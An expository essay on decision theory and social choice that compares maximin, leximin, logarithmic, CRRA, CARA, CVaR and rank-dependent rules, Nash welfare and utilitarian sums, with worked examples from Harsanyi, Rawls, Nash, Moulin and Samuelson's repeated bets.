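### The minimum as a limit of CRRA and CARA

The minimum over outcomes is the limit of both standard families of utility function as their risk aversion grows. Let m be a gamble's worst outcome and p its probability. If γ is above 1 and m is positive, the CRRA certainty equivalent is

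(Σ pᵢ xᵢ^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ)) = m · (Σ pᵢ (m/xᵢ)^(γ−1))^(−1/(γ−1)).

For every outcome better than m, the ratio m/xᵢ is below 1, so (m/xᵢ)^(γ−1) shrinks toward zero as γ grows. The sum therefore approaches p, the probability of m, and the certainty equivalent is close to m · p^(−1/(γ−1)), which approaches m. For an even chance of 4 or 100, the certainty equivalent at γ = 10 is already down to about 4 · 2^(1/9), or 4.3.

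The corresponding steps for CARA give

−(1/α) ln Σ pᵢ e^(−αxᵢ) = m − (1/α) ln Σ pᵢ e^(−α(xᵢ−m)) ≈ m + (1/α) ln(1/p),

which also approaches m as α grows. In both cases a rare worst outcome needs a much larger parameter than a common one. The table gives certainty equivalents for gambles that pay 4 or 100.

| Utility | Even chance of 4 | One-in-a-million chance of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CRRA, γ = 10 | 4.3 | 18.6 |
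| CRRA, γ = 100 | 4.03 | 4.6 |
| CARA, α = 1 | 4.7 | 17.8 |
| CARA, α = 10 | 4.07 | 5.4 |
| Minimum | 4 | 4 |

Making the worst outcome less likely raises the certainty equivalent at any finite γ or α, and its probability stops mattering only in the limit. A designer who likes the minimum's caution but wants the agent to prefer a smaller risk of the same disaster can therefore use a large finite value.

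### Near zero

The minimum falls by the same amount as the worst outcome, even near zero. If the worst outcome drops from 1 to 0.01, the minimum falls by 0.99, and a further drop to 0 lowers it by only 0.01. The natural logarithm falls by 4.6 over the first drop and without limit over the second. Unlike the logarithm, the minimum is also defined for negative outcomes, so a maximin agent can prefer a worst case of losing 10 to one of losing 1,000.

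This lets the agent rank disasters by how bad they are, but not by how likely they are. It prefers a 99% chance of 5 to a one-in-a-billion chance of 4 if both gambles otherwise give 100. The logarithmic agent makes the opposite choice, because it weights outcomes by their probability as long as they are all above zero.

If every option could end in ruin and ruin always counts as 0, the minimum, like the logarithm, cannot rank the options. An option with a 1% chance of ruin and one with a 99% chance both score 0. Replacing minus infinity with a finite number does not help the minimum, because it ignores the probabilities that distinguish the two options.

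### Harsanyi's flight

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi gives a well-known objection to maximin. He imagines someone in New York who can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but who would have to fly to Chicago on a plane that might crash. The worst outcome of going to Chicago is death, which is worse than a poor job in New York, so a maximin agent must stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. Harsanyi adds that such an agent could never drive over a bridge, because it might collapse.

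His target was the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin to argue for principles of justice. Rawls imagined people choosing these principles without knowing what position they would hold in society. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls distinguished the maximin rule for uncertain choices from the principle of favouring the worst-off people, which he defended on separate grounds.

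*Minimizing Maximin* (Hubin, 1980) lists three reasons Rawls gave for using maximin in this special situation: the people choosing do not know the probabilities, they care little about gains above a minimum they can secure, and other rules could lead to intolerable institutions. The first reason is a good reply to the flight example, since plane crash statistics are available and Rawls did not recommend maximin for ordinary risks.

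Harsanyi denies that anyone can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone can choose between a bet that pays $100 if candidate X wins an election and one that pays $100 if X loses. Harsanyi argues that whoever picks the first bet implicitly gives X at least a 50% chance of winning. By the same reasoning, a maximin agent acts as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly so.

This inference assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. By Harsanyi's reasoning, someone indifferent between red and black in Ellsberg's urn B gives each colour a 50% chance. Yet the same person prefers to bet on urn A, where each colour also has a 50% chance. Harsanyi can call this irrational because it violates independence, but the two sides dispute whether independence applies when the probabilities are unknown.

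A worst-case rule also does not always imply near-certainty of the worst possibility. Wald showed that, under general conditions, a minimax procedure is also the best one for an agent with a particular prior, which he called least favourable. For a bet on urn B, the minimax procedure is to choose the colour by tossing a fair coin, which guarantees a 50% chance of winning. The least favourable prior for this bet gives red and black equal chances.

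But a lack of probabilities does not by itself justify maximin. As Hubin points out, it is equally a reason to use maximax, which picks the option with the best possible outcome. Rawls needs a further reason for pessimism, and his claim about gains above a minimum could provide one. Hubin tests this claim on one of Rawls's examples, which has three options and three states.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
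|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| B | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin picks C. If states 2 and 3 are equally likely, a risk-neutral agent picks C only when state 1 has more than a 21% chance. Hubin then supposes that utility flattens above 5, so that A gives −7, 5.3 and 5.7, B gives −8, 5.2 and 5.9, and C gives 5, 5.1 and 5.3. This lowers the threshold to about 2.6%. With u(x) = min(x, 5), C is the best choice whenever state 1 has any chance of occurring. An agent with a capped utility can therefore make the same choice as maximin here while maximising expected utility.

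Hubin doubts that people care so little about gains above the minimum. Most Americans have more than any reasonable minimum, but they still consider a $5,000 raise significantly better than a $500 one. He also notes that maximin guarantees the minimum only if some option never falls below it, because a decision rule cannot create a safe option.

Where such an option exists, other rules also guarantee the minimum. Hubin cites the philosopher R. M. Hare's suggestion to secure the minimum first and then maximise utility. Suppose another option gives 4, 22 and 36 in the three states. If 4 is enough, this option looks more sensible than C, but maximin still selects C because C's minimum is 5. Hare's rule fits Rawls's stated reason better than maximin does. A designer who knows what level counts as harm should probably prefer Hare's rule, at least when some option is certain to keep the agent above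 that level.

### Which outcomes count as possible

Harsanyi assumed that the person choosing a job had no chance of dying soon from anything except a plane crash. Without this assumption, a fatal street accident is possible in New York, so both jobs have death as their worst outcome and maximin ranks them equally. If the designer leaves out both the plane crash and the street accident, maximin selects the Chicago job. The choice therefore depends on which unlikely events the designer happened to consider.

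Ignoring events below some probability does not solve the problem. If the cutoff is one in a million, a crash risk of one in 900,000 rules out the flight, while a risk of one in 1.1 million has no effect. The designer could also split the larger risk into crashes caused by storms and crashes caused by engine failure, each of which might fall below the cutoff.

Leximin depends on the list in a different way. Suppose the possible states are a street accident that would kill only someone who stayed in New York, a plane crash, and no accident. Each job leads to death in one state, so leximin compares the second-worst outcomes and picks Chicago. If the designer splits the plane crash into a storm crash and an engine crash, Chicago then leads to death in two states and New York in only one. Leximin now picks New York, although no probability has changed.

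Gustafsson proves that this problem affects every plausible rule for choices without probabilities. His proof starts with two options that pay (2, 1) and (1, 2) in two states. They are equally good by symmetry. If splitting the second state makes no difference, (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) are equally good too. But (1, 2, 2) is as good as (2, 2, 1) by symmetry, so (2, 1, 1) must be as good as (2, 2, 1). This is absurd, because (2, 2, 1) is better in one state and worse in none. The proof also assumes transitivity and that adding an option does not change how the agent ranks the others. Maximin avoids the contradiction only because it violates strong dominance.

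A related problem arises when one state is terrible whatever the agent does. If a nuclear war would leave every option at 0, every option has the same minimum, so maximin can't distinguish between them. Milnor (1951) studied axioms for rules of this kind in *Games Against Nature*. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that his axioms still single out maximin when the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. When payoffs in some states are always lower than in all others, the axioms also permit a rule that ignores the bad states. Ignoring them is sensible if the agent can't affect how bad they are. But if a shelter would raise the payoff in a nuclear war from 0 to 1, ignoring war means ignoring the benefit of the shelter.

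The list matters less if the agent uses a set of probability models. Suppose death has a utility of 0, the New York job 50 and the Chicago job 100. If the chance of a crash is somewhere between one in 10 million and one in a million, an agent that follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule assumes one in a million and values going to Chicago at 99.9999. Adding another fatal accident to the list, with a chance of at most one in a billion, lowers this value by no more than 0.0000001. The designer has to defend upper limits on the probabilities, but a small error in a limit has little effect.

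### Between the average and the minimum

Several rules lie between the average and the minimum even when the agent knows all the probabilities. The soft minimum of a list of outcomes is −(1/β) ln Σ e^(−βxᵢ), which changes smoothly with every outcome. A small rise in xᵢ raises it by e^(−βxᵢ) / Σ e^(−βxⱼ) times as much. For outcomes of 4 and 5 with β = 1, these shares are 73% and 27%, whereas the minimum responds only to the 4. An optimiser that follows the slope of the soft minimum therefore takes the 5 into account as well.

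This version sums over the listed outcomes without weighting them by probability. At β = 0.1, the soft minimum of the list (4, 100) is almost exactly 4, but that of (4, 4) is −2.9. Multiplying each term by its probability fixes this and gives the CARA certainty equivalent with α = β. An even chance of 4 or 100 is then worth 10.9 at β = 0.1. Designers who add a soft minimum to an objective should check whether their formula includes the probabilities.

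Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction q of outcomes. For an even chance of 4 or 100, the worst half consists entirely of 4s, so any q up to 50% gives 4. The worst 75% gives (0.5 · 4 + 0.25 · 100)/0.75 = 36, and the worst 100% gives the mean of 52. CVaR can also be written as

max over c of { c − E[max(c − x, 0)]/q }.

The expectation is the same expected shortfall that an agent with utility min(x, c) minimises. CVaR adjusts the cap c to each gamble, so the agent does not need to decide in advance how much is enough. Its drawback is that it ignores everything outside the worst fraction q of outcomes. With q = 5%, a gamble with a 5% chance of paying 4 scores 4 whether it otherwise pays 5 or 100.

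Rank-dependent utility orders the outcomes from worst to best and values a gamble at

u(x₁) + Σ r(P(x ≥ xᵢ)) · (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)),

where the sum starts with the second-worst outcome and r is an increasing function with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility has this form. With u(x) = x and r(p) = p², equal chances of 4, 50 and 100 are worth 4 + (4/9) · 46 + (1/9) · 50 = 30, compared with an average of 51.3.

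Other choices of r give several of the rules above. If r(p) = 0 for every p below 1, the value is the minimum. If r(p) = λp for every p below 1, the value is a weighted average of the mean and the minimum, much like the criterion that Chanel and Chichilnisky favour. CVaR corresponds to r(p) = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/q).

When r is convex (curves upward), as r(p) = p² is, the agent also behaves as if it were unsure of the probabilities. This follows from an earlier result of Schmeidler's that Gilboa and Schmeidler describe. The agent values a gamble at its lowest expected utility over all the probability models that give each event A at least r(P(A)). For an even chance of 4 or 100 and r(p) = p², every such model gives each outcome at least a 25% chance. The worst model gives 4 a 75% chance, so the gamble is worth 28. In *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, Dean and Ortoleva (2012)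 build on this connection with a generalised preference for hedging, which covers both caution about unknown probabilities and an attraction to certainty when the odds are known.

The rules differ most when the worst outcome is rare. The table gives certainty equivalents for gambles that otherwise pay 100.

| Rule | Even chance of 4 | One-in-a-million chance of 4 | One-in-a-million chance of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
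| Logarithm | 20 | 99.9997 | 0 |
| Minimum | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cap, c = 50 | 27 | 49.99995 | 49.99995 |
| Soft minimum with probabilities, β = 0.1 | 10.9 | 99.85 | 99.78 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 4 | 99.998 | 99.998 |
| Rank-dependent, r(p) = p² | 28 | 99.9998 | 99.9998 |

The capped values look low only because no outcome counts for more than 50. CVaR at 5% equals the minimum for the even chance, but the rare disasters barely lower it because it multiplies their probability by only 20.

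In a rank-dependent rule, a worst outcome with a small probability p gets a weight of 1 − r(1 − p), which is roughly p times the slope of r at 1. Giving a one-in-a-million disaster a weight of 10% therefore requires a slope of about 100,000. CVaR with q set to one in 100,000 has this slope, and it values the one-in-a-million chance of 4 at 90.4. But an agent who uses this rule also values any gamble with at least a one-in-100,000 chance of 4 at 4, so it treats most everyday risks exactly as a maximin agent would.

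## Combining several people or several objectives

A designer may have to turn the amounts that different people receive, or a machine's results on several objectives, into a single score, just as with the outcomes of a gamble. Suppose a policy can give two people (1, 100), (5, 30) or (9, 9). The sum is highest for (1, 100), at 101. The sum of logarithms ranks options in the same order as the product, which economists call Nash welfare. It is highest for (5, 30), whose product is 150, compared with 100 and 81 for the other two. The minimum is highest for (9, 9).

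### From the sum to the minimum

All three rules belong to the CRRA family, with people in place of equally likely outcomes. The certainty equivalent becomes the equally distributed equivalent, the amount that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. *Comparing Income Distributions* describes γ in this setting as relative inequality aversion, by analogy with relative risk aversion.

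| γ | (1, 100) | (5, 30) | (9, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 50.5 | 17.5 | 9 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 10 | 12.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 9 |
| No limit (minimum) | 1 | 5 | 9 |

The option (5, 30) comes first only when γ is between about 0.91 and 1.84. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.9 is enough to put (1, 100) back in first place. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, similarly found that the ranking of countries by inequality is very sensitive to this parameter.

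A designer can choose γ by thinking about small transfers. An extra unit for someone with x adds x^(−γ), so a unit for the person with 5 counts as much as 6^γ units for the person with 30. That is 6 units at γ = 1 and 36 at γ = 2. Under the minimum, no number of extra units for the person with 30 counts as much as one for the person with 5.

Atkinson's index of inequality is one minus the ratio of the equally distributed equivalent to average income. Sattinger (2019) contrasts it with Hugh Dalton's older index, which compares average utility with the utility of average income. With logarithmic utility, Dalton's index depends on the currency unit. For incomes of $1 and $100, it is 41% when calculated in dollars and 19% in cents, whereas Atkinson's index is 80% in both.

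*Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains that the Gini index also compares the average with an equally distributed equivalent, but weights people by their rank. For two people, the poorer gets a weight of ¾ and the richer ¼, the same weights that r(p) = p² gives in a rank-dependent rule. The option (1, 100) is then equivalent to 25.75 for each person and ranks first, because the richer person's gains keep the same weight however rich that person becomes.

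Moulin (2002), in *Cardinal Welfarism*, derives the CRRA family from three conditions on a continuous ranking. First, people who get the same utility from two options should not affect which option is better. With three or more people, the ranking must then come from a sum Σ g(uᵢ). Second, moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one should never make things worse, provided the total stays fixed and both people stay within the original gap. This condition, the Pigou–Dalton principle, makes g concave. Third, multiplying everyone's utility by the same number should not change the ranking, which leaves only the logarithm and powers, as it did for gambles.

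If adding the same amount to everyone's utility should not change the ranking, the exponential −e^(−βu) replaces the powers, and the resulting rule ranks options as the soft minimum does. With β = 0.1, this rule chooses (5, 30) over the equal option, and it still does after everyone gains 10. But multiplying all the original amounts by ten makes it choose the equal option.

### Scales and zero points

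The three rules respond differently when the designer changes how to measure people's utilities. The table names each option by its original amounts.

| Change | Sum | Logarithm | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 100) | (5, 30) | (9, 9) |
| Multiply the first person's utility by 10 | (1, 100) | (5, 30) | (5, 30) |
| Add 10 to both people's utility | (1, 100) | (1, 100) | (9, 9) |
| Add 10 to the first person's utility only | (1, 100) | (1, 100) | (5, 30) |

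Multiplying the first person's utility by 10 gives (10, 100), (50, 30) and (90, 9). Every product is ten times larger, so their order stays the same, but the highest minimum is now 30, from the second option. The first option still has the highest sum, but with a multiplier of 12 the third option, originally (9, 9), would have it.

Adding 10 to both utilities gives (11, 110), (15, 40) and (19, 19). The gap between the two people is now smaller in proportion to their utilities, so the most unequal option now has the highest sum of logarithms.

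Each rule therefore requires different information. To use the minimum, a designer must be able to tell whether one person is better off than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls this a level comparison. Its result stays the same when everyone's utility undergoes the same increasing transformation, such as taking the logarithm. The sum's choice can change under such a transformation, and here taking logarithms would switch it to (5, 30). To use the sum, the designer must be able to compare the size of one person's gain with the size of another's loss, but need not know who is better off. Nash welfare requires no comparison between people, but each person's zero must be meaningful. For the remaining values of γ, people's utilities must share both a unit and a zero.

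Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that if a designer knows only how each person ranks three or more options, no rule for combining those rankings can satisfy a few reasonable conditions, including that no single person dictates the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem still holds if each person's utility has its own arbitrary scale and zero. Nash welfare avoids this impossibility because it measures each person's utility from a zero that is not arbitrary.

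A welfare measure that ignores the scale of each person's utility has practical advantages. The price of anarchy compares the best result a group could reach with the result when everyone pursues their own interests. In a game from *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026), rescaling one player's utility changes the price of anarchy if welfare is the sum of the players' utilities, but not if it is their product.

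Moulin also points out that nobody can manipulate Nash welfare by scaling their reported utilities up or down. Under the sum, the first person above can get 9 instead of 1 by reporting utilities twelve times too high. Under the minimum, the second person can get 100 instead of 9 by reporting utilities a hundred times too low. People can still gain under Nash welfare by misreporting their zero. If the first person claims that 4 is no better than nothing, the reported options become (−3, 100), (1, 30) and (5, 9). The first is now unacceptable, and (5, 9), whose true utilities are (9, 9), has the higher product of the other two.

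Choosing the zero of each person's utility can be difficult even for an honest designer. Moulin considers where to put a facility on a road when people want to live close to it. Suppose the road is one kilometre long, two people live at the start and one lives halfway along. If each person's utility is one minus their distance from the facility in kilometres, maximizing Nash welfare puts the facility next to the pair. The designer could instead set each person's zero at the farthest the facility could be from their home, which is one kilometre for the pair and half a kilometre for the other person. Maximizing Nash welfare then puts the facility a third of the way along the road. Maximizing the sum of utilities puts it next to the pair in both cases.

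One way to avoid an arbitrary zero is to measure each person's gain from a fallback, such as what they would get without an agreement. Adding 10 to every outcome, including the fallback, then leaves the gains unchanged. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which studies how to learn from the preferences of several parties, notes this advantage. It uses Nash welfare as its main example because, under it, differences in scale cannot make one party dominate.

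### Results that single out each rule

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what deal two rational people would reach. He set each person's utility at zero for the outcome without cooperation, and allowed lotteries between deals. He required that no other available deal be better for both people, that they gain equally if their positions are symmetrical, and that the chosen deal stay the same if other deals become unavailable. Only the deal with the highest product of gains meets these conditions.

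To prove this, Nash rescales the two utilities so that the deal with the highest product gives (1, 1). No available deal can then have gains totaling more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The available deals therefore fit inside a symmetrical square with one side on the line where gains total 2. If everything in the square were available, the first two conditions would select (1, 1). Removing the unavailable deals leaves (1, 1), so it remains the choice.

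In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The sum of the gains would be higher if Bill kept the ball, since he would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4. If Jack's utilities were ten times larger, Nash's solution would be the same, but the deal with the highest sum would have Bill give up everything he owns for at most a pen, leaving him worse off than with no deal.

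Nash's conditions describe a bargain between equals, which may not be what a planner should aim for. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, apply the product to a whole society. They assume an origin, one of the worst states for everyone, and prove that the product measured from it satisfies several criteria for a reasonable social welfare function.

Independence of scale singles out the product of utilities, or Nash welfare, even without a bargaining model. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) states that Nash welfare is essentially the only rule whose ranking stays the same when each person's scale changes separately, and that the sum is essentially the only one whose ranking stays the same when each person's zero moves separately. According to Moulin, leximin is the only ranking that satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle and stays the same whenever a single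 increasing transformation is applied to everyone's utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a theorem of Deschamps and Gevers leaves only two rules, leximin and the sum, though the sum may break ties in different ways. The theorem assumes that people's utilities share a scale and a zero, but that multiplying all of them by the same positive number or adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the ranking. It also assumes that the ranking treats people alike, favours anything that benefits someone and harms nobody, and ignores people whom the choice doesn't affect. A further condition, minimal equity, prevents the person who will be best off anyway from always getting their way. The theorem excludes Nash welfare because adding 10 to everyone's utility can change its ranking.

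Another result favours Nash welfare for allocating indivisible items. Suppose two people must share four identical items, and the first values each item at 1 while the second values each at 3. Maximizing the sum of utilities gives all four to the second person. Maximizing the minimum gives three to the first and one to the second, so both have a utility of 3. Maximizing Nash welfare gives them two each. Under the other two rules, one person would prefer the other's items even if one of those items were removed. *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2023) proves that, among a broad class of rules based on utilities, only Nash welfare always avoids this kind of envy. The guarantee applies when some division gives everyone a positive utility.

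### When someone has nothing

If one person has zero in every option, every option's Nash product is zero. The options (0, 5, 5) and (0, 100, 100) then have the same Nash product and the same minimum, although the second is much better for two people and worse for nobody. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst-off person in each option, so it prefers (0, 100, 100).

Moulin gives an example in which such ties are hard to avoid. A town has to choose a site for toxic waste, and each resident's utility is their distance from it. If someone lives at every possible site, the minimum utility is zero whichever site the town chooses. Leximin breaks the tie by choosing the site where the fewest people live.

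Leximin can also depend on how many people are saved when the minimum does not. Suppose a place in a lifeboat is worth 10 to each of five people and swimming is worth 1. Saving two people gives utilities (1, 1, 1, 10, 10) and saving three gives (1, 1, 10, 10, 10). The minimum is 1 in both cases, but leximin ranks saving three higher because the third-lowest utility is then 10 instead of 1.

A designer can repair Nash welfare by first maximising the number of people with utility above zero and then maximising the product of their utilities. Like a lexical utility that puts avoiding ruin first, this rule lets nothing outweigh lifting one more person above zero. It chooses (0.001, 0.001, 0.001) over (0, 100, 100), as does leximin. But when two options have the same number of people above zero, large gains to some people can offset losses to others, so the rule prefers (0, 4, 100) to (0, 5, 5),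 whereas leximin prefers (0, 5, 5).

People whose utility is just above zero create a different problem. Under Nash welfare, raising one person's utility from 0.01 to 0.02 makes up for halving another's from 100 to 50. This is reasonable if 0.01 means near-starvation, but not if it is only an artefact of where the designer put zero.

### Averaging before or after combining

When outcomes are uncertain, the designer must choose whether to average over the possibilities before or after combining people's outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people gets 10 and which gets 0. Each person's expectation is 5, so the minimum of the expectations is 5. But someone gets 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the expected minimum is 0. The order also matters with logarithms. Summing the logarithms of the expectations gives the coin toss the same value as 5 each, but the expected sum of logarithms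 is minus infinity, the same as if both people got 0.

The table also shows a milder gamble, with all results as equivalent amounts per person.

| Rule | 10 and 0, average first | 10 and 0, combine first | 9 and 1, average first | 9 and 1, combine first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Logarithm | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Minimum | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Averaging each person's utility over the possible outcomes before combining the utilities takes fair chances into account. If two patients need the only available dose of a drug, tossing a coin seems fairer than simply giving it to the first patient. With a utility of 10 for getting the dose and 0 for going without, the minimum of the expected utilities is 5 for the coin toss and 0 for giving the dose to the first patient, while the expected minimum is 0 for both. Nash likewise accepts that a fair bargain may be a lottery in which only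 one person gains.

But a planner who averages each patient's outcomes before taking the minimum may never stop tossing the coin. Once it lands, one patient is due to get 10 and the other 0, so the minimum is 0. Another toss would give each patient 5 on average, so the planner wants to toss again. To avoid this, the planner has to commit to the first result or count the chance that the losing patient already had.

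Combining the patients' utilities before taking the expectation avoids endless tosses, but it can override a preference that everyone shares. If the amounts are utilities, both patients prefer the coin toss, with an expected utility of 5, to a certain 4. A planner who maximises the expected minimum still chooses the certain 4 for both.

Only the sum, possibly with different weights for different people, avoids both difficulties, as Harsanyi proved in 1955. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts that he applied von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions to a society's preferences over lotteries and required those preferences to respect individuals' own. This is a strong argument for the sum if the numbers are each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The argument is weaker for incomes, where a concave function may just describe what money is worth to people. Anyone who thinks that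 a fair coin toss is better than either of its two equally good results rejects the independence condition in Harsanyi's theorem.

### Several objectives in one agent

With several objectives instead of several people, fairness no longer matters, and the right rule depends mostly on how the objectives work together. The sum is suitable when the objectives are perfect substitutes, meaning that a gain in one replaces a loss in another at a constant rate. For example, two ferries that carry 10 and 4 tonnes across a river can together carry 14. If the worst objective limits the result, the objectives form a weakest link and the minimum is the better rule. A road with two bridges in a row, with limits of 10 and 4 tonnes, can take trucks of up to only 4 tonnes.

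Between these extremes, the CRRA formula allows partial substitution. *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) uses economists' name for the family, constant elasticity of substitution, and writes ρ for 1 − γ. The elasticity, 1/γ, measures how readily one objective can replace another. It is infinite for the sum, 1 for the logarithm and zero for the minimum.

A designer who uses the minimum for this reason gets no caution about risk along with it. Suppose that a machine scores 4 for speed and 6 for accuracy, and a gamble would multiply both scores by the same random factor k. Since

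min(4k, 6k) = 4k,

the expected minimum depends only on the average of k. The machine would give up its sure (4, 6) for a 1% chance of (404, 606) and a 99% chance of (0, 0), because the expected minimum rises from 4 to 4.04. The expected minimum is averse to gambles that upset the balance between objectives, but risk-neutral about gambles that scale them all together.

Nash welfare raises the same issue less obviously. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it as the geometric mean and notes that its logarithm is another standard objective. The geometric mean, the product and the sum of logarithms all rank sure outcomes in the same order, but their expected values rank gambles differently. Suppose two scores are both multiplied by k, which is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The expected geometric mean is the same as for a sure k of 1. The expected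 product is 25% higher, because k² averages 1.25, so an agent that maximises it seeks risk. The expected sum of logarithms is lower than for the sure outcome. A designer who wants an agent to raise the lowest score and avoid risk can maximise the expected value of ln min(x₁, x₂), which takes the minimum before applying a concave function.

The order of averaging and taking the minimum also matters. If a machine is perfectly fast but wholly inaccurate on half its tasks, and perfectly accurate but extremely slow on the other half, its average speed and average accuracy both look acceptable. When every task requires both qualities, the designer should take the minimum for each task and then average. For objectives that add up over time, such as a factory's yearly output of two products, it makes more sense to add first and then take the minimum.

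Scores on different objectives rarely share a unit. Taking the minimum of a speed of 4 and an accuracy of 6 assumes that a point means the same on both scales. A sum of logarithms avoids this assumption, which makes it attractive for combining learned rewards, but it still depends on where each scale has its zero.

### Priority to the worst-off

Rawls argued that a just society should allow inequality only where it benefits the people who have least. Shenoy and Martin trace the leximin version of this principle to his 1971 book, *A Theory of Justice*. He applied the principle to primary goods, such as income and opportunities, rather than to utility, which is harder to compare between people. He put liberty first and did not allow it to be traded for other goods.

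Part of Rawls's case is that nobody deserves their natural talents. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, shares the view that the benefits of talent should go into a common pool. This view is a good reason to start from equality, but it does not show how much the better-off should give up for a small gain to the worst-off. Dividing the pool to maximize the sum of logarithms would also be consistent with it.

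Rawls's other argument is that people who did not know their own position in society would use maximin, since a whole life is at stake. The economists Vickrey and Harsanyi had already considered the same choice and concluded that people would maximize the sum of utilities. Someone equally likely to be any of n people has expected utility Σ uᵢ/n, and so favours the society with the highest total. Arrow objects to Rawls's argument that utilities in Vickrey and Harsanyi's sense already reflect aversion to risk. If 1, 9 and 100 are such utilities, a person with an even chance of being either member of society prefers (1, 100) to (9, 9) by definition. If they are incomes, a risk-averse person may well prefer (9, 9), but that is a reason to use a concave function of income and does not require the minimum.

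Arrow also repeats a long-standing objection that, under the minimum, any gain to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to others, as long as they don't fall below that person. He imagines medical procedures that barely keep people alive, give them little satisfaction, and cost so much that everyone else becomes poor. A society that maximizes the minimum would apparently have to adopt them. In this example, as in Harsanyi's case of the person who must refuse to fly, one very bad position alone determines the choice.

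Rawls replied that such conflicts would not arise in practice. In the societies he had in mind, raising the prospects of the better-off also raises those of the worst-off, for example because higher pay covers the cost of training. Arrow answered that it is easy to find changes that help the rich and hurt the poor, such as cutting both welfare payments and taxes on high incomes. And if everyone's prospects always rose together, maximizing the minimum and maximizing the sum would lead to the same policies, so Rawls would have no reason to insist on the difference. A better reply is that Rawls meant his principles for choosing institutions, not for individual decisions such as whether to fund a treatment. This weakens the medical example, but a health system is also an institution, and its rules could produce the same result.

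How much priority the worst-off should get also depends on what is at stake. In a simplified version of a case from Moulin, ten people share a radio. Seven like one station and three like another. Maximizing the sum of utilities means playing the majority's station all the time, maximizing the minimum means giving each station half the time, and maximizing Nash welfare means giving them 70% and 30%. For music, the proportional split seems fair. If the stations carry news that each group needs from its home town, equal time is more attractive. If the groups are in two sinking boats and a rescuer can reach only one, Moulin thinks almost everyone would save the seven.

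A finite γ can give the worst-off strong priority without making it absolute. Suppose one person has 5 and a million others have 100 each. Raising the one person's amount by 0.01 justifies small losses to the others totalling about 0.2 at γ = 1, 4 at γ = 2 and 32,000 at γ = 5.

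## Repeated gambles and many copies of one agent

A utility curve that suits a single choice may have different effects when an agent faces a long series of gambles, or when thousands of copies of the agent face the same one. *Risk and Uncertainty* (Samuelson, 1963) describes a bet that Samuelson offered some lunch companions, with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets.

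The bundle of 100 bets has an average gain of $5,000, and Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?* puts the chance of losing money at only about 1 in 2,300. Samuelson proved that the colleague's answer, though it sounds sensible, conflicts with expected utility theory if the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the bundle could bring him to.

### Samuelson's theorem

Let Wₙ be the agent's wealth after n bets. If the agent would refuse one more bet at any wealth it might have by then, the nth bet lowers expected utility whatever happened before:

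E[u(Wₙ) | Wₙ₋₁] < u(Wₙ₋₁).

Averaging both sides over the results of the first n − 1 bets gives E[u(Wₙ)] < E[u(Wₙ₋₁)]. The same step applies to each earlier bet, so the whole bundle has a lower expected utility than not betting. For the argument to cover 100 bets, the agent has to refuse the single bet at every wealth from $9,900 below its starting point to $19,800 above it.

The colleague appealed to the law of large numbers, but Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, stresses that this law concerns averages, not sums. Over 100 bets, the standard deviation of the average gain falls from $150 to $15, while that of the total rises to $1,500. Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1, which would divide the risk instead of adding to it. An agent with almost any smooth utility function accepts a favourable bet that is small enough. Likewise, an insurance company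 becomes safer for each owner by adding owners, not simply by insuring more ships.

The premise about wealth is restrictive. Samuelson warned in a footnote that an agent might accept a long sequence if single bets became acceptable at higher wealth and losses were not infinitely bad at lower wealth. Ross shows that, under expected utility theory, agents quite commonly accept long sequences of good bets in this way.

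The averaging step also relies on a rationality assumption that Stefánsson calls event-wise dominance, which is that an agent should prefer one option to another if it prefers that option given each event in some list that covers all possibilities. Someone who rejects expected utility theory because of its treatment of risk will probably reject this too. Under Buchak's rank-dependent rule with u(x) = x and r(p) = p², one bet is worth −$25 at any wealth, two are worth −$12.50 and three are worth $9.40. So the agent would refuse a third bet after any result of the first two, but would accept all three as a bundle.

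### Bundles under different utility functions

The table shows how much a binding bundle of Samuelson's bets is worth to agents that start with $1,000.

| Utility | 1 bet | 9 bets | 10 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $50 | $450 | $500 |
| Logarithm | $39 | $368 | −$1,000 |
| CARA, α = 0.001 | $39 | $349 | $388 |
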